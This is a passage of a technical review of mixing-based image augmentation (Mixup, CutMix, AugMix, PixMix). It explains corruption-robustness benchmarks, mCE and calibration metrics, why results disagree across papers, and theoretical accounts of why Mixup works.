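# Mixing-based image augmentation from Mixup and CutMix to AugMix

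## What mixing-based augmentation is and how its effects are measured

Mixing-based image augmentation is a family of techniques for training image classifiers on blended images. Mixup (2017) averages two training images, while CutMix (2019) pastes a piece of one into the other, and both blend the class labels to match. AugMix (2019) distorts a single image in several ways, blends the distorted copies and keeps the label unchanged. Most of these methods make a classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, but their effect on noisy, blurred or restyled images varies far more.

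*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tested four network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. On average, the networks misclassified 5.4% of the test photographs with ordinary training, 5.0% with CutMix and 5.1% with AugMix. On corrupted copies of those photographs, the error rates were 29.0% with ordinary training, 30.3% with CutMix and 12.5% with AugMix. CutMix and AugMix therefore had similar error rates on clean images, but CutMix's error rate on corrupted images was more than twice that of AugMix.

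### Training, labels and the limits of fitting the data

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class it knows. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training requires images with labels. A one-hot label puts all the probability on one class, so a cat picture in a cat-or-dog problem has the label (1, 0). A soft label spreads the probability, for example 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, compares the label $y$ with the predicted probabilities $p$:

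$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot cat label, more confidence in "cat" always lowers the loss. With the 0.7/0.3 label, the loss is lowest, at 0.61 (using natural logarithms), when the network predicts exactly 0.7 and 0.3. The loss rises to 1.39 if the network predicts 99% cat, so the soft label limits how confident the network should be about that picture.

Standard training picks the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

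$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The goal is a low average loss over every image the classifier might be given, but nobody can compute that average, so training minimizes the average over the available examples (the "empirical risk") instead. ERM constrains the network only at the training images, so a large enough network can drive the training loss close to zero and still behave almost arbitrarily on slightly different inputs. It can also rely on any regularity that happens to predict the label, including fine pixel patterns that a little noise destroys. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by adding wave patterns to CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time. An ordinarily trained network tolerated broad waves, but its error rate went above 80% on some of the finer ones.

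The standard remedy is data augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network has to fit many versions of each. Nearly everyone uses random crops and horizontal flips, and a network trained with only those two is the baseline here. Earlier studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that networks trained on distortions such as noise and blur tend to memorize the particular distortion, so a network trained on one kind of blur can still fail on another.

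### Mixing the label or keeping it

The most useful way to sort the methods is by what happens to the label.

Label-mixing methods blend two images and their labels. Mixup takes a weighted average of the two images, pixel by pixel, and of their labels. The mixing coefficient λ is the first image's weight, so mixing a cat with a dog at λ = 0.7 produces the soft label above. CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another and weights the labels by each image's share of the pixels. Later variants choose the pasted region by saliency, an estimate of which parts of a picture matter most to its class. Others blend the network's internal features instead of pixels. Some blend only summary statistics of those features, and a few of these keep the original label. There is also work on which pairs of images to mix when the training data come from several sources.

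Label-preserving methods alter an image and keep its label. Cutout blanks out a square patch. AugMix applies short random chains of operations, such as rotation and posterizing, to copies of an image and blends the results with the original. PixMix blends in fractals and other intricate pictures. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *PixMix* that a fractal belongs to no particular class, so the image can keep its original label. AugMax, IPMix and NoisyMix extend AugMix. AugMax chooses blends that are hard for the network, IPMix mixes at the level of whole images, patches and pixels, and NoisyMix injects noise.

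Each approach rests on an assumption that can fail. Label mixing assumes that an image made of 70% cat pixels should get a 70% cat label, whatever those pixels show. Label preservation assumes that altering an image doesn't change its class, but the AugMix paper notes that swapping a bird's colours may turn it into a different kind of bird.

### Corrupted test sets and mean corruption error

The main test of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 artificial corruptions to them:

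- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each test set has 10,000 images.

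Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the aim is to measure performance on corruptions the network has not seen. They supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. The rule against training on the 15 also limits which operations augmentation methods can use. To comply, AugMix excludes Cutout and the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations.

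Some corruptions are much harder than others, so on ImageNet-C the convention is to divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

and papers usually multiply both by 100. According to the table of AlexNet errors in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet averages 88.6% error on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness. Suppose a new model has errors of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% across the five severities of Gaussian noise. These sum to 300 against AlexNet's 443, so the corruption error is 67.7. On brightness, suppose the errors are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%. The sum is 150 against 282.5, a corruption error of 53.1.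 If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 60.4, although the model misclassifies 45% of the images.

Because an mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors and is not a percentage of images, a value above 100 means only that the model does worse than AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unevenly. Reducing the error rate by ten percentage points lowers the corruption error by 17.7 points on brightness and 11.3 on Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50, the standard network in this literature. Multiplying back through AlexNet's errors gives an average error rate of about 61%. On the CIFAR sets, the AugMix and PixMix papers report plain average error without the division, though the PixMix paper still labels it mCE.

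A model may have a lower mCE because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which first subtracts the clean error to measure how much accuracy a model loses when images are corrupted. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error dropped from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose to 105.0. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because its clean error was lower.

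In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr to test whether results on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs carry over to real ones. Methods that did well on the simulated blurs mostly did well on the photographs too, but the gains were smaller. AugMix cut a ResNet-50's average error from 65% to 54% on the simulated blurs, and from 58.7% to 54.4% on the photographs.

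### Unfamiliar corruptions, renditions and new places

A method may do well on ImageNet-C because its augmentations happen to resemble the benchmark's 15 corruptions, even if none is identical. ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar") uses ten other corruptions, which Mintun, Kirillov and Xie chose in 2021 to look unlike the originals. They include checkerboards, plasma patterns, concentric waves, sparkles and refraction. CIFAR-10-C̄ is the small-image counterpart. Papers usually report ImageNet-C̄ results as plain error rates. For example, the baseline ResNet-50 in the PixMix paper misclassifies 61.0% of the images.

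ImageNet-R (R for renditions) contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, embroideries and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, with no artificial damage added. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered them mostly from Flickr. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so the renditions are new to a network trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 has 7.9% error on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

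Dataset shift is the broader term for any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. It often comes from a change of place, equipment or time, such as a hospital using a different scanner from the one that produced the training images. Researchers call each such source of data a domain. The same team tested these changes under controlled conditions with Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize 20 types of business from images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Its error was 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, 28.3% on pictures from 2018 and 56.7% on pictures from France. None of the augmentation methods they tried helped much with the French pictures, where the shopfronts themselves are different objects, while noise, blur and artistic style mostly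 change an image's texture.

### Confidence: calibration and out-of-distribution detection

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The AugMix and PixMix papers both measure the mismatch with the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

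where $C$ is the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. In practice one sorts the predictions by confidence, cuts them into bins (of 100 predictions each in the AugMix paper) and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the other common measure, averages the absolute gaps instead of squaring them:

$$ECE = \sum_{i} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

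Here $B_i$ is the $i$-th bin and $n$ is the number of predictions. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 5%, but the RMS error is 7.1% because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Neither shows whether a model is overconfident, as when it is 90% confident but 80% accurate, or underconfident, as when it is 60% confident but 75% accurate.

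Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and corrupted images make this worse. Across the four networks in the AugMix paper, the baseline's RMS calibration error averaged 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C. A poor model can still have a low calibration error. For example, a classifier that guesses at random and gives every class equal probability is roughly calibrated.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also uses confidence, in this case to flag images unlike the training data. A model trained on animals will assign some animal class to a picture of a house number, ideally with confidence low enough for a threshold to catch the mistake. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image. Perfect separation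 gives 100%, and chance gives 50%.

AUROC can fall below 50%. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs of places. Its AUROC was 96.6% against house numbers but only 41.9% against computer-generated blobs, which means it tended to score the blobs as more familiar than actual places. Its average over seven foreign datasets was 64.2%. An averaged AUROC therefore depends heavily on which foreign datasets are included.

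### Why mCE values from different papers do not line up

The baseline ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6 in the AugMix paper and 78.2 in the PixMix paper. Hendrycks and Dietterich had 76.7. Its clean error is 23.9% in all three, so nothing in the clean results would alert a reader to the difference. AugMix's own score moves around as well:

| Paper | Baseline mCE | AugMix mCE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
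| *AugMix* (2019) | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 |
| *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) | 76.7 | 65.3 | 11.4 |
| *PixMix* (2021) | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 |

The 80.6 most likely comes from different training code. In the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues list the familiar ResNet-50 at 76.7 and mention that they trained another with a different codebase and got 80.6. They do not call it the AugMix baseline, but the number matches and the two papers share authors. The gap also varies by type of corruption. On noise the two baselines are within two points of each other, while on fog the corruption error is 75 in the AugMix paper and 66 in the older one. The PixMix paper does not explain its 78.2.

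AugMix's gain is smaller in the PixMix paper at least partly because Hendrycks and colleagues left out its consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on different versions of one image, which needs at least three times the memory per batch. Within that paper, PixMix scores 65.8 and beats AugMix by 5.2 points. Measured against each paper's own baseline, however, PixMix gains 12.4 points and the full AugMix gains 12.2. Neither comparison is quite fair, and a proper one would train both methods in full with the same code.

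File formats are another source of disagreement. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every "Gaussian noise" image also has slight compression damage. Some researchers avoid this by generating the corruptions in memory. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) scores the two versions separately for that reason. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, strongly recommend the released files for consistency. The divisor can also vary. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines are in use and specifies whose AlexNet numbers it adopts.

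*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports two legitimate values for the same baseline ResNet-50 in one table. The model scores 0.753 on the released files, with all 15 corruptions and AlexNet as the divisor. It scores 1.00 in another column, which uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression and divides by the baseline itself.

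## Mixup: averaging two images and their labels

Mixup is the simplest label-mixing method. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) implement it in a few lines of code and report that it adds almost no computation. They train the network on points between training images to fill the gaps that empirical risk minimization (ERM) leaves. They describe this as a form of vicinal risk minimization, which means training on the neighbourhood of the data.

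### The algorithm

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a mixing coefficient λ from the distribution Beta(α, α), where α is a setting that the user fixes in advance.
2. Pair each image in the batch with another training image at random.
3. Average the two images pixel by pixel, and average their one-hot labels with the same weights:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

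4. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's prediction for $\tilde{x}$ and the soft label $\tilde{y}$, and update the network as usual.

Each image's partner can come from a shuffled copy of the same batch, which worked as well as loading a second batch. In the published code, all pairs in a batch share one λ. When both images in a pair belong to the same class, the label stays one-hot. At test time the network gets unmixed images.

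Take a cat picture and a dog picture with λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Suppose the network predicts 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% horse. The loss is

$$-0.7\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.358 + 0.361 = 0.719$$

against the minimum of 0.61 for this label. The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target: −0.1 for cat, 0 for dog and +0.1 for horse. The update therefore raises the cat score, lowers the horse score and leaves the dog score alone. With a pure cat label, the gradient for dog would have been +0.3, and the update would have pushed the dog score down even though there is a faint dog in the picture.

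### What α controls

The density of Beta(α, α) is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly all draws are close to 0 or 1, so each blend is practically a single image with its own label, and training approaches ERM. As α grows, λ concentrates around one half. The percentages below are calculated from this density.

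| α | Average share of the fainter image | Blends that are at least 95% one image | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 58% | ResNets on ImageNet (2017) |
| 0.4 | 16% | 36% | ResNeXts on ImageNet (2017) |
| 0.8 | 23% | 15% | vision transformers (2026) |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | CIFAR (2017) |
| 8 | 40% | almost none | CIFAR-10 with wrong labels (2017) |

So the original ImageNet setting for ResNets was mild: more than half of the training images were almost unblended.

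### Accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images with crops, flips and distortions of scale and aspect ratio, then added Mixup. They measured error on the 50,000 validation images after 90 or 200 epochs (passes through the training set).

| Network | Epochs | ERM error (%) | Mixup error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
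| ResNet-101 | 90 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 90 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 200 | 21.3 | 20.1 |

The 0.2-point gain for ResNet-50 at 90 epochs is weak evidence by itself, because it is about the size of the sampling error on 50,000 images and the ERM figure comes from an earlier paper by another team. The 200-epoch results are much more convincing. Extra training did not improve the ERM networks, but it lowered the error of ResNet-50 with Mixup by another 1.2 points. This may be because a network trained with Mixup almost never gets the same blend twice, so later epochs still supply new examples.

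At 90 epochs, the larger networks also gained more than ResNet-50. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped on ImageNet, while large values led to underfitting, where the network no longer fit even the real training images well. On CIFAR-10, the network still fit the real training images well even when it was trained only on equal averages of two images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that larger networks would tolerate a larger α. Their small speech experiment fits that idea, since Mixup at α = 0.2 cut the larger network's test error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised the smaller one's from 10.3% to 11.3%.

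The CIFAR experiments used a fixed α of 1 and 200 epochs of training. Mixup lowered the error of PreAct ResNet-18, a small ResNet variant, from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. Two larger networks also improved, by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and about two on CIFAR-100.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the CIFAR experiments used a weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) that suits Mixup better than ERM. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, ERM's error was 5.53% with weaker weight decay and 5.18% with stronger, while Mixup's was 4.24% and 4.68%. With each method at its better setting, Mixup's gain is 0.9 points instead of 1.3. The paper doesn't report this comparison for CIFAR-100.

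### Training on wrong labels

A large network can memorize wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues expected Mixup to make this harder, since the network would also have to memorize blends of the wrongly labelled images. They replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, left the test labels unchanged and trained PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs.

When 80% of the training labels were random, ERM had 73.9% test error and Mixup, with α = 32, had 30.9%. Mixup probably did better because it learned few of the random labels. The ERM network reproduced over 99% of them and the Mixup network 15%. A network that ignored the random labels would match about 10%, if they were spread evenly over the ten classes. However, Mixup also fit the correct labels less well, with 18.9% training error on them against 0.6% for ERM.

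Part of the 43-point gap comes from training the ERM network too long. Its error was 36.5% at its best epoch and later rose to 73.9%. Mixup's best was 25.3%, so stopping each run at its best epoch would reduce the gap to about 11 points, but finding that epoch requires a set of clean labels. Dropout, the established remedy, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Its error at the end of training was 35.1%, so Mixup was clearly better, but by a far smaller margin than over ERM. Combining Mixup with dropout lowered the error to 24.8%.

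Mixup also doesn't prevent memorization. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests this more directly by training a network on CIFAR-100 to predict random labels alongside the real classes, with Mixup applied to the images and both sets of labels. A larger α lowered accuracy on the random labels, but substantial memorization remained even at α = 10.

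### Which parts of the method matter

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change might help without the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18. Each error below is from the better of two weight-decay settings and, for label smoothing, also from the best smoothing strength.

| Training method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 5.18 |
| Mixup | 4.24 |
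| Mixup with partners from each image's 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98 |
| Average the images, keep the label of the stronger one | 5.17 |
| Average images of the same class only | 5.23 |
| Label smoothing alone | 5.02 |
| Average the images, with label smoothing | 4.98 |
| Add Gaussian noise to the images | 5.04 |

Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the correct class to all the others, regardless of what is in the picture. It helped slightly, while averaging the images with a single label did not help. The large gain came only when the label included both blended classes and their proportions. With 10,000 test images, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between the other rows are too small to rank them. Blending the network's internal features instead of the pixels gave 4.44% when done early in the network, but little or no gain from the third of five positions onward.

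Blending only images from the same class removed the gain. *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (2018) introduced SamplePairing, which averages two images equally and keeps only one label. It similarly improved accuracy much less when both images came from the same class. SamplePairing's improvement seems to contradict the 5.17% in the table, but its training schedule may explain the difference. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes SamplePairing as switching on and off at intervals and then stopping entirely, so the network finishes its training on normal images.

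Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging three or more images in preliminary experiments. It cost more computation and brought no further gain.

### Between-Class learning

Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*, reached nearly the same method from audio. They had trained networks to predict the mixing ratio of two sounds, since a mixture of sounds is still a sound and a listener can tell which one is louder. They argued that the same should work for images, even if the blend looks odd to people, because convolutional networks process pixels much as they process waveforms. In a footnote, they date Mixup to 25 October 2017 and their first image results to a presentation on 26 July.

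The basic version draws the mixing ratio uniformly, as Mixup does at α = 1, but always pairs images from different classes. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term independent of the network, so the gradients are the same. A refined version, BC+, subtracts each image's mean pixel value before mixing and rescales the blend, because averaging two unrelated images reduces contrast.

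The results resemble Mixup's, including the benefit of longer training. On ImageNet, a ResNeXt-101 had 20.4% error with standard training after either 100 or 150 epochs. With Between-Class learning, it had 19.9% after 100 epochs and 19.4% after 150. On CIFAR-10, an 11-layer network's error fell from 6.07% to 5.40% with Between-Class learning and to 5.22% with BC+. The results on CIFAR-100 were less consistent. Three of five networks improved, one hardly changed, and a ResNeXt-29 got worse, with error rising from 17.0% to 18.2%.

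Tokozume and colleagues tested their own design choices on the 11-layer network, averaging ten runs of each, and their CIFAR-10 results agree with Mixup's. Blending images of the same class gave 5.98% error, hardly better than standard training. Blends of three classes gave 5.32%, no better than blends of two. Labeling each blend with only the class of its stronger image gave 6.35%, worse than not mixing. Always pairing different classes gave 5.22%, slightly better than the 5.31% from pairing at random, so Mixup's simpler random pairing loses little.

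### Mixup in the training recipes of 2026

Recent recipes often combine Mixup with CutMix and several single-image augmentations, especially for vision transformers. *Masked Swingers* (2026) applies either Mixup (α = 0.8) or CutMix (α = 1.0) to each batch, with equal probability. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same two values and calls its setup standard, following the DeiT recipe for vision transformers. Both also use label smoothing, random erasing of image regions, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations.

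Papers differ in how they use Mixup. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) trains a small vision transformer with α = 0.2, one of the values used in the 2017 Mixup paper. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses Mixup and CutMix to train one large teacher network and its student, but not in its main ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt training.

Mixup still helps some networks but not others when training already includes a lot of other augmentation. Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, trained four compact vision transformers with and without Mixup at α = 0.8, using three random seeds each. Training always included cropping, flipping, colour changes and random erasing, which together are much stronger augmentation than in 2017. The figures are accuracies, listed from the smallest network to the largest.

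| Network | ImageNet, no mixing (%) | ImageNet, Mixup (%) | CIFAR-100, no mixing (%) | CIFAR-100, Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 77.9 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| ViT-Little | 79.4 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| ViT-Medium | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.3 | 80.8 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

On ImageNet, Mixup hurt the two smallest networks and helped only the largest. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer training images, it helped all four. This looks like the underfitting seen in 2017. Longer training also improved the results of mixing relative to training without it. When Bassam and colleagues extended ImageNet training from 110 to 320 epochs, the usual alternation of Mixup and CutMix went from 1.7 points worse than training without mixing to 0.6 points worse on ViT-Wee, and from 0.6 points worse to 0.6 points better on ViT-Little. They did not tune α for each network, so a milder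 setting might have avoided hurting the small ones.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) switched Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing on or off together, so their results cannot isolate the effect of Mixup. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the three together raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.2% with the common optimizer AdamW and from 74.5% to 81.2% with the newer Muon. On Pl@ntNet-300K, a plant dataset with many rare species, they raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.4% with Muon but lowered it from 71.0% to 63.6% with AdamW. Rare species suffered most under AdamW, as shown by the drop from 28.9% to 16.3% in accuracy averaged equally over all species.

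## Theoretical explanations of why Mixup works

Mixup trains a network on blended images unlike those it will later classify, so it isn't obvious why this should help with ordinary photographs. Most explanations treat training on the blends as a penalty on networks whose output changes too sharply between images. A more recent explanation is based on which visual features the network learns. Nearly all of this theory assumes that test images come from the same source as the training images, which limits what it can predict about noisy or restyled images.

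### Vicinal risk minimization

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000) proposed vicinal risk minimization as an alternative to ERM. It replaces each example $(x_i, y_i)$ with a distribution $\nu_i$ around it, called its vicinity, and gives all the vicinities equal weight:

$$P_{\text{vic}} = \frac{\nu_1+\nu_2+\dots+\nu_n}{n}$$

Training then minimizes the average loss on samples from $P_{\text{vic}}$. If every vicinity is a single point, this is ERM. Chapelle and colleagues used a Gaussian vicinity:

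$$\nu_{\text{Gauss}} = \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x};\,x_i,\sigma^2 I)\;\delta(\tilde{y}=y_i)$$

Here $\delta$ puts all the probability on the stated value, so this amounts to adding random noise to the pixels and keeping the label. A sample from the Mixup vicinity is

$$(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) = (x_i,y_i)+(1-\lambda)\big[(x_j,y_j)-(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

where $j$ is a training example picked at random and λ is the mixing coefficient. This vicinity stretches from $x_i$ towards every other training image, and the label changes along the way. A Gaussian vicinity around a cat picture contains only cats. The Mixup vicinity also tells the network how quickly "cat" should give way to "dog".

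In the 2017 Mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that Mixup's blended labels push the network to behave linearly between training images, which is about the simplest behaviour possible and reduces erratic predictions. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with Mixup and one without, on blends of training images. The Mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output changed less sharply as the input changed. But it had trained on such blends, so the comparison doesn't explain why it should do better on unblended photographs.

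Linear regression shows how much the two vicinities differ. Suppose a model predicts a number as $w^\top x + b$ and training minimizes the squared error. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, work out both cases. Gaussian noise adds $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, which is the familiar ridge penalty that favours small weights. With Mixup, let $r_i$ be the model's error on example $i$. Its error on a blend is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_j$, and averaging the square over all pairs gives

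$$R_{\text{Mixup}} = (1-2c)\,R_{\text{ERM}} + 2c\,\bar{r}^2, \qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean error. At α = 1, $c$ is 1/6, so the Mixup loss is two thirds of the ERM loss plus one third of the squared mean error. ERM already makes the mean error zero by adjusting $b$, so both losses have the same minimizer and Mixup changes nothing.

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that Mixup has no effect here. Similarly, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained on high-dimensional Gaussian data are very likely to end up the same with or without Mixup. A theory of Mixup's gains on images therefore has to involve the curvature of the network or of the loss.

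### Expanding the Mixup loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. The two-class case is the easiest to follow. Let $f(x)$ be the network's raw score, $p$ the resulting probability of class 1, and $y$ a label of 0 or 1. The logistic loss is

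$$\ell(x,y)=\log\left(1+e^{f(x)}\right)-y\,f(x)$$

The derivation has three steps.

1. The loss is linear in $y$, so the loss on a mixed label is λ times the loss with label $y_i$ plus (1 − λ) times the loss with label $y_j$. On average, this equals blending the images and picking one of the two labels at random, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. If $x_i$ always denotes the image whose label was picked, its weight follows Beta(α + 1, α) instead of Beta(α, α).
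2. Write the blend as $x_i + a(x_j-x_i)$, where $a = 1-\lambda$ is the partner's weight. Expand the loss around $x_i$, keeping terms up to $a^2$.
3. Average over all partners and all values of $a$.

Step 1 also helps explain one of the 2017 ablations. In this equivalent procedure, the label comes from the fainter image a quarter of the time when α = 1. A variant that always used the stronger image's label removed those cases and gave no gain on CIFAR-10.

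The result is the ERM loss plus three terms:

$$L_{\text{Mixup}}\approx L_{\text{ERM}}+R_1+R_2+R_3$$

$$R_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x}-x_i)$$

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}_j\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(x_j-x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$R_3=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_j\Big[(x_j-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(x_j-x_i)\Big]$$

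Here $\nabla f$ is the input gradient, which measures how the score responds to each pixel, $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $\bar{x}$ is the average training image.

$R_2$ penalizes input gradients. It is never negative, and it is large when the score changes quickly along directions in which training images differ. The factor $p(1-p)$ gives the most weight to images whose predictions are uncertain.

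$R_1$ shrinks predictions. For a class-1 image, $p-y$ is negative, so the term increases the loss when the score falls from that image toward the average image. The network can reduce this penalty by keeping its scores closer to the average image's score. $R_3$ depends on the network's curvature and can have either sign. It is zero almost everywhere for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear.

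The expansion assumes that the network is twice differentiable and that the loss has the form above, though other smooth functions can replace the logarithm. It is accurate only when blends stay close to the original image, and for photographs they probably don't. At α = 1, the partner's average weight in step 1 is one third, and blending a cat picture one third of the way to a dog changes it considerably. Lowering α makes strong blends less common without making them weaker.

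Approximations of the Mixup loss still worked well in small experiments. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate loss stayed close to the exact one for a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Carratino and colleagues derived their own expansion and used it to train LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The training and test results resembled those of real Mixup, although Carratino and colleagues had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable.

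The approximation can still fail badly when a network is very confident. If a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, multiplying its weights by a huge number drives the ERM loss and all three penalties towards zero, but the exact Mixup loss stays well above zero. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu et al., 2023) proves that at α = 1 this loss cannot go below $(C-1)/2C$ for $C$ equally common classes, which is 0.25 for two classes and 0.45 for ten.

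Zhang, Deng and colleagues also bound the gap between training and test loss for linear models with a loss of this form. The Mixup penalty reduces to a multiple of $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$, where θ holds the weights and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The bound grows with $\sqrt{\text{rank}(\Sigma)/n}$, while the same technique applied to ridge gives $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 10,000 images of 3,072 pixel values that vary in only 100 independent directions, these factors are 0.10 and 0.55. Mixup should therefore generalize better when the data vary in few independent directions.

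This part of the theory does not cover the values of α that image classifiers normally use, which are 1 or less. The multiplier in the simplified penalty is the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$ over Beta(α + 1, α), which is infinite unless α is greater than 1.

### Shrunken images and correlated noise

Carratino and colleagues start from an exact identity. Every blend has a stronger image, whose weight θ lies between one half and one. Let $\bar\theta$ be its average. The Mixup loss equals the ordinary loss on modified images and labels with random noise added to both:

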